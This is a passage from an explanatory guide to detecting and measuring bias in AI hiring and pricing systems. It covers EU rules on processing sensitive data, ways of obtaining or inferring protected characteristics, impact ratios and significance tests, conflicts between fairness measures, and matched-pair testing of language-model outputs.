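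Van Bekkum interprets the test using rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. A firm must define its aim precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works. Comparing the interview rates of disabled and other applicants in a random sample of last quarter's applications is much easier to defend than "improving fairness", which would be too vague. Sampling exposes fewer people's data, but the firm should calculate beforehand how many people it needs, since too small a sample could miss a real gap.

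#### The safeguards

Article 4a sets six conditions, which apply to every firm that uses it:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The firm sets technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the firm documents their access.
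- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm's data protection records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into checks a firm can make: whether its logs record every access, whether it has fixed a retention period, and whether it has written down the exact purpose, such as comparing a model's accuracy across ethnic groups.

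Synthetic data, the artificial records in the first condition, are a weaker alternative to real data than they seem. Van Bekkum notes that creating representative synthetic data requires a sample of real sensitive data. Synthetic candidates can be used to test how a model scores people, but they can't show what happened to real applicants.

The ban on sharing is a problem when several firms each hold part of the evidence. The recruitment firm can't send candidates' ethnicity to the insurer so that the insurer can compare job offers. But the insurer can send its list of offers to the recruitment firm, if ordinary privacy rules allow it, because a job offer is not sensitive data. The firm that holds the sensitive data should therefore do the comparison.

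Deleting the data also causes problems. If the firm finds no bias, it has nothing to correct, so only the retention period determines when to delete the data. Once it has deleted the data, it can't repeat the comparison with a better method or check an opposing expert's figures in court. It should keep the totals for each group, which don't identify anyone if the groups are large enough, along with the method and the model version.

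#### The GDPR still applies

Article 4a lifts the ban on sensitive data, but a firm also needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds for processing personal data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground for developers, since Article 10 obliges them to examine their data. Deployers have no such duty, so the insurer might have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. It would then have to tell candidates about the processing and let them object. If many did, the remaining sample could be unrepresentative.

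### Does the permission cover monitoring after launch?

Van Bekkum argued that the original exception did not cover monitoring. It permitted "bias detection and correction" but did not mention monitoring, and it referred to the developer's duty to examine training, validation and testing data. Van Bekkum concluded that lawmakers probably left monitoring out on purpose, so that firms would not process sensitive data continuously. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) reads the draft Omnibus in the same way. On this reading, a firm needs people's explicit consent under the GDPR to check a live system's results for ethnic bias.

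The final text makes it hard to argue that deployers may use the permission only for development data. The paragraph that covers them doesn't mention Article 10 or training, validation and testing data. Most deployers never train a model, so a permission limited to development data would be of little use to them. The recital includes deployers because their own actions can cause bias, which also suggests that the permission covers live use. The insurer can therefore probably use Article 4a to check its real hiring results.

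The developer of a high-risk system must monitor it throughout its lifetime, yet the developer's permission to use sensitive data still depends on the duty to examine development data. The developer could argue that a sample of live applications is a new testing dataset, but a regulator might disagree. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines that will cover bias detection. According to *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a final version could come by the end of 2026.

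Gardhouse and colleagues argue that firms must keep looking for bias in AI agents and correcting it, which makes the question more pressing. But even on the generous reading, the strict-necessity test and the deletion rule favour separate checks over a permanent database of candidates' ethnicity. A firm might run a check every quarter and after each model update.

### Asking people

The most direct method is to ask candidates. Their own answers are usually the best data on ethnicity, religion and disability, although the categories need careful definition. Van Bekkum notes that "ethnicity" means different things in different countries and that the Court of Justice has refused to define it by any single criterion.

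An employer in the EU usually can't rely on candidates' consent to collect data on protected characteristics, because candidates may fear that a refusal will count against them. He, Baranowska and colleagues propose that an independent body ask for the data instead, and only after candidates know their result. The employer should never learn who answered.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe about what would persuade them to share such data. When asked directly, respondents put privacy first, including what information the system would collect and how it would protect it. When they chose between hypothetical schemes, the purpose of the monitoring and the payment mattered more. They trusted research centres more than companies. Surprisingly, they were more willing to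 take part when a scheme asked for more data and used them more widely, perhaps because it then seemed more likely to achieve something. Because the choices were hypothetical, they are a weak guide to how many rejected candidates would actually fill in a form.

#### When some people don't answer

Missing answers can hide a gap completely. Suppose 200 disabled people and 800 others apply for a job, and the firm interviews 40 of the disabled applicants (20%) and 240 of the others (30%). All the interviewed applicants answer the disability question, but only 60 of the 160 rejected disabled applicants and 360 of the 560 other rejected applicants do. Among those who answered, the interview rate is 40% for both groups.

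| | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 of 200 interviewed (20%) | 240 of 800 interviewed (30%) |
| Those who answered | 40 of 100 interviewed (40%) | 240 of 600 interviewed (40%) |

The two groups now do equally well in the firm's data. Seventy per cent of applicants answered, which many firms would consider a good response rate.

Reweighting can correct for some missing answers. If graduates answer more often than non-graduates, the firm can give non-graduates' answers more weight. This works only if people with the same qualifications are equally likely to answer whether or not they are disabled. In the example, disability itself affects who answers, and the firm can't see this in its data.

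A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of possible results. Three hundred of the firm's rejected applicants gave no answer. If none of them is disabled, 40% of disabled applicants got an interview, compared with 27% of the others. If all of them are, the figures are 10% and 40%. The true rates lie between these extremes, a range wide enough to allow almost any conclusion about discrimination. He, Baranowska and colleagues recommend reporting such ranges when non-response may depend on the characteristic itself, but warn that they may be too wide to act on. Raising the response rate usually helps more than using a more sophisticated correction.

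### Matching records

A firm can avoid asking people about their protected characteristics if another organisation already holds that data. Van Bekkum suggests that national statistics offices, for example, might supply it in anonymised form. If privacy law allowed it, the recruitment firm could send the office a list of applicants and outcomes and receive only the interview rate for each ethnic group.

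Xin and colleagues studied car insurance in North Carolina by linking voter records, which include self-reported race, to average premiums by ZIP code. This kind of matching leaves out anyone missing from the linked records. Voter rolls, for example, omit non-citizens, who may be among those a hiring model treats worst. The insurer's own staff records have a more basic flaw for this purpose, since they cover only the people it hired.

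### Inferring ethnicity from name and address

When nobody has the answers, US firms and regulators often estimate them with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method combines two kinds of census figures: how people with a given surname divide between racial and ethnic groups, and what share of each group lives in a given area. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

P(B given surname and area) = P(B given surname) × P(area given B) ÷ [P(B given surname) × P(area given B) + P(A given surname) × P(area given A)]

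Suppose that 60% of people with a candidate's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. The candidate's area is home to 0.02% of the country's B members and 0.005% of its A members. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.0002 = 0.00012 for B and 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.00002 for A. The probability that the candidate belongs to B is 0.00012 divided by the sum of the two results, 0.00014, or about 0.86. If the two area figures were swapped, it would be about 0.27.

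A later version of BISG adds first names. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics doubted that they were reliable enough to justify the size of the penalties. Meta adopted a method based on BISG to reduce racial bias in how it delivers advertisements, as part of a settlement with the US government, according to *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023).

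Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses, is little help with disability, religion or sexual orientation, and it needs detailed population tables that many countries lack. The EU's GDPR restrictions on data "revealing" ethnic origin probably also apply to BISG estimates, because their purpose is to reveal it.

#### How wrong estimates distort a gap

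Most errors in BISG don't cancel out, because putting people in the wrong group makes the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a firm interviews 40% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. If 80% of the people BISG labels B are B and 20% are A, their interview rate comes out at 32%. If 90% of those it labels A are A and 10% are B, their rate comes out at 39%. The ratio is now 0.82, so a firm whose contract sets the alarm at 0.80 would not report the disparity.

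Xin and colleagues prove this shrinking effect for regression analyses, which compare groups while holding other factors constant. It can occur even when the method classifies most people correctly.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap, because the method's mistakes aren't random. It is more likely to misclassify a Black applicant as white if she lives in a mostly white area. If Black applicants in such areas earn more than Black applicants elsewhere, those the method still labels Black will be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and a lender's approval gap will look larger than it is. Xin and colleagues review two mortgage studies that found BISG overstated racial gaps and a later study of loan approvals that found it understated them. In their own North Carolina data, the errors varied with the racial make-up and prosperity of each ZIP code and could make the estimated gap too large or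 too small. A firm therefore can't correct its figures by adding a standard margin.

The method works better for some people than for others. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a study of the method for LinkedIn's members, cites reports that the method performs worse for younger people, possibly because its data come from the 2010 census. Both weaknesses matter for a call centre that hires many school-leavers.

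The usual way to estimate disparities from inferred race assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded details. That is implausible in a search for racial discrimination. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other details. This is more believable for a tax audit than for a language model that reads CVs, since the surname itself may affect the model's output.

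A firm can use inferred ethnicity to decide where to look for bias, but the inferences are seldom accurate enough to clear a model of it. The firm should use the estimated probabilities only for group totals and never record an estimate as a fact about a candidate. If even a few hundred people report their own ethnicity, the firm can check how far the estimates are off and in which direction.

### Computing results without seeing the answers

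He, Baranowska and colleagues designed a system that would let a recruiter measure gaps without learning any candidate's ethnicity. It uses secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques by which organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses such techniques to measure pay gaps across employers. The team included staff of the job site InfoJobs, and four kinds of participant have a role:

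- The developer sets up the monitoring system and receives reports of any problems.
- The deployer, here the recruitment firm, holds the applications, scores and outcomes.
- A trusted third party, such as a research centre or a charity, collects the sensitive answers.
- Candidates decide whether to give them.

The recruiter and the third party carry out the calculation without the software supplier, which sees no individual records.

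1. The recruiter's site sends the candidate to a page that the third party runs, with a code in place of a name. The candidate answers or declines.
2. The third party turns the answer into a number, say 3 for a particular ethnic group. If the candidate declines, it records −1, so that the recruiter can't tell who answered.
3. It adds a random number, say 8,146, and sends the result, 8,149, to the recruiter. It keeps −8,146 and deletes both the original answer and the random number. Neither remaining number reveals anything alone, but together they add up to 3.
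4. The two organisations' computers test whether each hidden answer equals 3 and combine the result with the recruiter's record of who got an interview. Throughout, the answers stay split.
5. Only totals come out, such as the interview rate for each group, with a margin of error. A dashboard shows how they change over time.

The design does not settle when to ask candidates for their data. Its legal argument depends on asking them after they know the result, but in its technical description they go to the third party's page straight after applying. Asking later makes consent more credible, but rejected candidates may be less willing to answer. The researchers leave that effect to future studies.

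#### What it cost

The team ran the system on InfoJobs' data from January to June 2024, covering 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates. One run took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. A data scientist, with help from other staff, spent about five months building the system, mostly joining databases and designing the dashboard. In a separate test on invented candidates, the results matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly.

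Computing time is therefore no obstacle to a monthly check, at least for a large firm. But InfoJobs simulated the third party on its own systems, and a check run between two separate organisations would probably be slower. The trial also used only age and gender, which candidates had already given to the site, so it did not test whether they would tell an outside body their ethnicity or religion.

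#### What people must still trust

The third party sees each answer before splitting it, so candidates have to trust it to delete the original. The privacy guarantee also assumes that both organisations follow the procedure and don't collude, since they could read every answer by combining their halves. The recruitment firm should not pick a third party that depends on it for most of its income.

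The totals can also reveal who someone is. If only one candidate in a group applied and the dashboard shows a 0% interview rate for that group, the recruiter may be able to guess who it was. The designers recommend a minimum number of candidates per group, mainly to make the figures reliable, but this also reduces the risk of identifying someone.

Regulators have not yet decided who may act as the third party and who should oversee it. A firm could start with sex and age, as InfoJobs did, because they are not special-category data, but this would not show how its model treats disabled or ethnic-minority candidates.

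## Measuring unequal results in decisions

Once the recruitment firm has data on candidates' sex or ethnicity, it can compare how the screening model treats each group. Such comparisons use rates, such as the share of women who reach interview, for systems that select or refuse people, and averages for systems that score people or set prices. A gap in either needs further investigation, because chance or a real difference between the applicants may explain it.

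### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group

Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and the firm interviews 400 of the men (50%) and 76 of the women (38%). The impact ratio for women is 38 ÷ 50, or 0.76.

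Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

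The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* describes the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb that keeps enforcement agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. The agencies never intended it to define discrimination, so a firm with a ratio of 0.85 may still be discriminating.

The four-fifths rule has lost its official backing. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal results alone and so pushed them to hire by race. The EEOC then approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines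 and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports a 2–1 vote on 8 December and notes that disparate-impact liability under Title VII remains. New York City's bias audits still report impact ratios, and a contract can use them whatever the EEOC does.

The impact ratio can mislead when a system accepts most people. The EEOC's questions and answers give the example of a rule against applicants with arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, which looks acceptable. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be refused, and the agencies would have treated this as adverse impact. A lender or insurer that turns away few customers should therefore also compare refusal rates and check the gap in percentage points, since a refusal rate of 0.2% is twice a rate of 0.1% but the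 difference affects very few people.

### Could the gap be chance?

An impact ratio of 0.75 can come from thousands of decisions or from seven. The two-proportion z-test estimates how easily luck could have produced the gap:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The part after the division sign is the typical gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same chance of being selected. For the 1,000 applicants above, p is 0.476 and this typical gap is about 0.039, so z is 0.12 ÷ 0.039, or about 3.0.

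By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. Luck alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in 20.

| Applicants | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio | z | Gap in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 of 800 | 76 of 200 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 12 (4 to 20) |
| 100 | 40 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 15 (−9 to 39) |
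| 200,000 | 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 1 (0.6 to 1.4) |

With 100 applicants the ratio is worse than with 1,000, but the evidence is much weaker. If the firm had interviewed one more woman in place of one man, the ratio would have been 0.82. Chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly a quarter of the time. That doesn't show that the model is fair, because the data are also compatible with a gap of 39 points against women.

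With 200,000 applicants, the gap is almost certainly real, since luck would produce one like it about once in 130,000 times. It is also small, and whether it matters can't be settled by calculation. If women had reached interview at the men's rate, 1,000 more of them would have done so. If the cause is a feature that the job doesn't need, the firm therefore has good reason to remove that feature.

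The impact ratio measures the size of a gap, and z measures how confident the firm can be that the gap exists. If the number of applicants quadruples and the rates stay the same, z doubles but the ratio doesn't change.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) counts a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.80 and the difference is statistically significant (z of at least 1.96). Requiring both avoids many false alarms, but it often misses real gaps that affect applicants to small employers. If women's true chance of an interview is 40% and men's is 50%, a firm needs about 390 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of a significant result. With 100 of each, the chance is about 30%. The EEOC gave this problem with small samples as its reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule.

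Conversely, a firm that relies on the ratio alone can mistake chance for a real difference when it has few applicants. If 100 men and 100 women all have the same 30% chance of an interview, the women's interview rate will still be less than 80% of the men's about 15% of the time. A firm with few applicants can add up its results over a longer period, or use results from similar hiring elsewhere, as the guidelines suggested.

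### Why each job needs its own figures

Adding up results from different jobs can hide discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues point out that if a model recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the total numbers of men and women recommended could still match.

They found a milder version of this in real data from pymetrics, a company whose models screened candidates by how they played online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 17.6% of the individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. With so many tests, some results will be significant by chance. Correcting for this reduced the figure to 10.6%, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications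 from Black candidates.

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the researchers expect the true number of affected people to be higher. This is plausible, but it assumes that applicants who didn't report their race fared much like those who did.

The same study found that among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than would happen if the decisions were independent. No impact ratio can detect this harm. A person whom one employer misjudges can normally try another, but the second may repeat the mistake if both use similar models from the same supplier. A recruitment firm that screens for many clients with one model should count how many candidates it rejects for every position they apply for.

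### Scores and prices

If the model gives scores, the firm can compare them before anyone applies a cut-off. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference:

d = (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within a group, and "pooled" means the firm combines the figures for both groups. If men average 62 points, women average 60 and the pooled standard deviation is 10, d is 0.2.

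Many people would call a difference of 0.2 small, but its effect depends on the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, the same two-point gap produces these results:

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 72 | 16% | 12% | 0.73 |
| 82 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.61 |

So the model passes the four-fifths rule with a lenient client and fails it with a selective one. The insurer therefore learns little from a developer's single published ratio unless the insurer uses the same cut-off. Some clients of pymetrics took its scores as a yes or no, some wanted a red, yellow and green system, and others divided candidates into five tiers.

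For prices, the firm should also report the gap in money. If an insurer's premiums vary widely, d can be tiny even if women pay £20 a year more than men on average.

### Equal error rates and calibration

The firm cannot tell from selection rates or average scores whether the model makes more mistakes about one group. To find out, it has to know how candidates would have performed.

Suppose a firm knows which candidates would do the job well: 50 of the 100 in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B. These shares are the groups' base rates. The firm's model gives each candidate either a 70% or a 20% chance of doing well, and the firm interviews everyone with a 70% score.

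| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Score 70% (interviewed) | 60, of whom 42 would do well | 20, of whom 14 would do well |
| Score 20% (rejected) | 40, of whom 8 would do well | 80, of whom 16 would do well |
| False negative rate: capable people rejected | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| False positive rate: unsuitable people interviewed | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

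The model is calibrated, which means that a score corresponds to the same real chance of doing well in each group. Exactly 70% of the candidates who score 70% would do well, whether they belong to group A or B. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the score itself and doesn't depend on later decisions. Yet a capable candidate from group B is more than three times as likely to be rejected as a capable candidate from group A.

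Equal error rates require the false negative rate and the false positive rate to be the same in both groups. Suppose a different model recommends 80% of the capable candidates and 20% of the others in each group. It recommends 50 people from group A, of whom 40 would do well, and 38 from group B, of whom 24 would. Recommended candidates therefore have an 80% chance of doing well if they are from group A and a 63% chance if they are from group B. A recruiter who noticed this would have a reason to trust recommendations of group B candidates less.

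*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula behind the conflict:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of selected people who would do well. The first bracket, p/(1 − p), is 1 for group A, where p is 0.5, and 0.43 for group B, where p is 0.3. If PPV and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, group B's false positive rate must be 0.43 times group A's.

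Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for capable people in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else. A model can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

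The theorem explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Later analyses found that its scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. These findings could both be true, because when rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score that is equally well calibrated for both is bound to have unequal error rates.

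*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. A firm can also bring error rates closer together by setting a different cut-off for each group. Firms can rarely do this in hiring, because Title VII forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, and in Britain such cut-offs would normally be direct discrimination.

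*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that, when base rates differ between groups, equal selection rates conflict with both equal error rates and calibration, which also conflict with each other.

#### Choosing between them

The choice of fairness measure should depend on who suffers from each kind of mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for decisions to detain someone, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold.

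A service provider can reason the same way. When the recruitment firm screens for interviews, a false positive wastes an hour of somebody's time, but a false negative denies a capable person the chance of a job, so the firm should look mainly at false negatives. A firm that flags insurance claims as possible fraud should look at false positives, because each one puts an honest customer under suspicion. If a firm sells a score that several clients will use with different cut-offs, calibration is probably the best choice, since nobody can calculate error rates until a client picks a cut-off.

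The available data may determine which measures the recruitment firm can use. The firm learns how well people do the job only if the insurer hires them, so it can't count the capable people it rejected. One remedy is to interview a small random sample of low scorers. If the insurer refuses, the firm can measure only selection rates and, among the people hired, calibration.

The firm should choose its main measure before it sees the results, since with enough measures it can usually find one that makes the results look good. It should still report the others. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) argues that a single measure can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see.

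### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Error rates and calibration compare the model's predictions with a recorded outcome, or label, which may itself be biased. COMPAS, for example, predicts arrests, and the police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime.

Suppose the insurer's managers rate 100 men and 100 women after a year, and 50 of each are in fact good at the job. The managers recognise all 50 good men but only 40 of the good women. A model that predicts these ratings perfectly will show no errors when tested against them, even though it misses one good woman in five. The ratings also make the base rates appear to differ, so someone might defend the model's lower scores for women as accurate.

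Making the data look balanced doesn't solve this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still revealed a gap of about 10%. In an audit study, researchers send employers applications designed to be comparable, so the result doesn't depend on past ratings.

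A firm can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes that depend less on opinion. The number of calls an employee resolves is a better measure than a manager's impression of "attitude", though it can still mislead if women get the more difficult customers. If two reasonable outcomes produce very different gaps between groups, the firm should investigate the labels before it adjusts the model.

### Combined groups and small samples

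A model can treat women fairly on average, and older people fairly on average, but still treat older women badly. In this example, 100 people in each combined group apply:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 interviewed | 50 interviewed | 95 of 200 |
| Women | 55 interviewed | 40 interviewed | 95 of 200 |
| Both sexes | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | |

The impact ratio is 1.00 by sex and 0.90 by age, but 0.73 for older women compared with younger women, with a z-score of 2.1. The EEOC said in its questions and answers that employers had no duty to compare such subgroups, because a neutral procedure with no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an impact on a combination of the two. That assumption is weak for models that learn how features interact, since such a model can count a career break against only some applicants.

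Combining characteristics quickly produces very small groups. Two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and disability status give 60 combinations, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of about 17 people in each. With groups this small, the highest success rate is usually partly due to luck, and using it as the benchmark makes every other group's ratio look worse. Comparing each group with all other applicants is safer.

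*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on decisions such as hiring, shows that some impact ratios are based on little data. Of its 34 ratios, one fell below 0.80. In that case, a Claude Sonnet model selected 50% of profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the result came from 24 invented profiles, and according to the paper, such a sample can't establish adverse impact in a deployed system.

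Ferrara proposes using an ordinary significance test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate, which gives a range of plausible values for the gap, for small ones. For the firm that interviewed 7 of 20 women and 40 of 80 men, a simple version that assumes nothing in advance about either rate puts the women's true rate between about 18% and 57%. It also gives a probability of nearly 90% that the women's rate is lower than the men's. This is more useful than a result of "not significant", which a busy manager will tend to read as "no problem".

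Ferrara's method also gives the smallest gap that can be detected for a group of a given size. If the insurer could detect only a gap of 30 points or more for its disabled applicants, it should report that it can't tell whether the model is fair to them. Reading individual cases or running matched-pair tests may then be the only way to learn more.

### Allowing for legitimate differences

A gap may arise because the groups differ in something the job requires. If the call centre requires Welsh, the firm should compare only the Welsh speakers in each group. When there are several such factors, analysts usually control for them with regression. This is especially important in pricing, since an insurer can lawfully charge customers more if it expects them to cost more.

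But controlling for a variable can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model selects for interview 50% of applicants who have always worked full-time and 25% of those who have worked part-time. Suppose also that 20 of 100 male applicants and 60 of 100 female applicants have worked part-time.

| | Always full-time | Has worked part-time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 40 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 45 of 100 |
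| Women interviewed | 20 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 35 of 100 |

The impact ratio is 0.78. The gap disappears once the firm controls for part-time work, because the model treats men and women with the same history identically. This is reasonable evidence against direct discrimination, but it proves nothing about indirect discrimination, because the penalty for part-time work is the rule that women would be complaining about. The insurer has to show that the job justifies the penalty, which a regression on interview rates cannot do.

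Controlling for factors that depend on earlier decisions is just as risky. If managers have promoted fewer women, comparing women and men of the same grade hides the part of the pay gap that those promotion decisions caused. Leaving out a real job requirement is the opposite mistake, because it makes a lawful difference look like bias.

Ferrara has also developed a test for rankings from models that auditors can't see inside. It removes the part of a ranking that legitimate features can explain and checks whether what remains depends on the protected characteristic. The auditor still has to decide which features are legitimate.

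These choices are likely to matter more in future US disputes. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that people who claim disparate impact must show that the employer's practice, rather than outside factors, caused the gap. Its opinion does not bind courts, but defendants will probably cite it when they ask for more controls. The firm should report the gap with and without controls, and justify each control with a reason that an outsider could check.

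### What staff do with the score

A model with equal results can still be part of an unequal process. Suppose it recommends 160 of 400 men and 160 of 400 women, an impact ratio of exactly 1.00. Recruiters then decide whom to interview:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed from the 160 recommended | 144 (90%) | 120 (75%) |
| Interviewed from the 240 not recommended | 24 (10%) | 8 (3%) |
| Total interviewed | 168 of 400 (42%) | 128 of 400 (32%) |

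The ratio after the recruiters' decisions is 0.76. The recruiters overrule the model in men's favour more often than in women's, and a test of the model alone would miss this. Staff can also make a biased model's results fairer, for example by reading the applications of people with career breaks more carefully.

How freely staff can depart from a model's recommendations depends on their workload. Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" from pymetrics as equivalent to rejection, because positions received about 2,400 applications on average and nobody could read them all. They also cite research on smaller applicant pools, where employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of the candidates the software ranked in the bottom half. When staff depart from the ranking that often, the model's scores are a poor predictor of who gets an interview.

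Looking only at the final result can also mislead. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the gap was not statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage, the ratio between women and men was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. The paper argues that such hidden gaps are the rule in AI-assisted hiring. Data from one agency can't establish that, although the pymetrics data are consistent with it. In the US, *Connecticut v. Teal* is also a legal reason to check each stage.

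The firm therefore needs a separate figure for each step, from the model's recommendation to the recruiter's choice and the insurer's offer. It should log what the recruiter saw and did and, when the two differ, the reason. It can then compare how often staff overrule the same recommendation for men and for women. In the example, recruiters turned down 10% of the recommended men and 25% of the recommended women, so retraining the model would not address the cause of the gap.

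## Testing generated answers for unequal treatment and slant

The recruitment firm's chatbot and the language model that summarises CVs for the insurer's hiring managers don't select or reject anyone, so they have no selection rates to compare. Either could still serve groups unequally, for example by giving women vaguer advice on pay. A matched-pair test can reveal this by giving a system two inputs that are identical except for a sign of a protected characteristic, then comparing the answers. Because the tester invents the identities, the firm doesn't need to know any real candidate's sex or ethnicity.

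The method is older than AI. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) explains that US fair-housing enforcement has long relied on pairs of buyers with similar backgrounds but different protected characteristics to check whether an agent recommends similar homes to both. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names.

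### Running the test

Suppose the firm wants to know whether its drafting tool recommends an interview as often for women as for men with the same CV. It could proceed like this:

1. Sample 1,000 CVs from the tool's real work and remove the names. The sample should include borderline candidates, because a name is unlikely to change the result for an outstanding one. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a test of mortgage decisions, spreads its invented applicants over 20 bands of credit score.
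2. Make two versions of each CV that differ in one cue, here a man's or a woman's first name. Use many names, so that one unusual name can't decide the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which tests AI-written CV summaries, draws on 320 first names and gives men and women of the same racial group the same surname.
3. Run each version several times, with the instructions, documents and settings of the live system.
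4. Score every answer without showing the scorer which name produced it. The score here is simply whether the summary recommends an interview.
5. Compare the two scores within each pair.

The results might look like this:

| | Woman's version recommended | Woman's version not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version recommended | 240 pairs | 60 pairs |
| Man's version not recommended | 30 pairs | 670 pairs |

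In 910 pairs the name made no difference. Of the other 90, 60 favoured the man and 30 the woman. If the name had no effect, those 90 pairs should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 30)² ÷ 90 = 10

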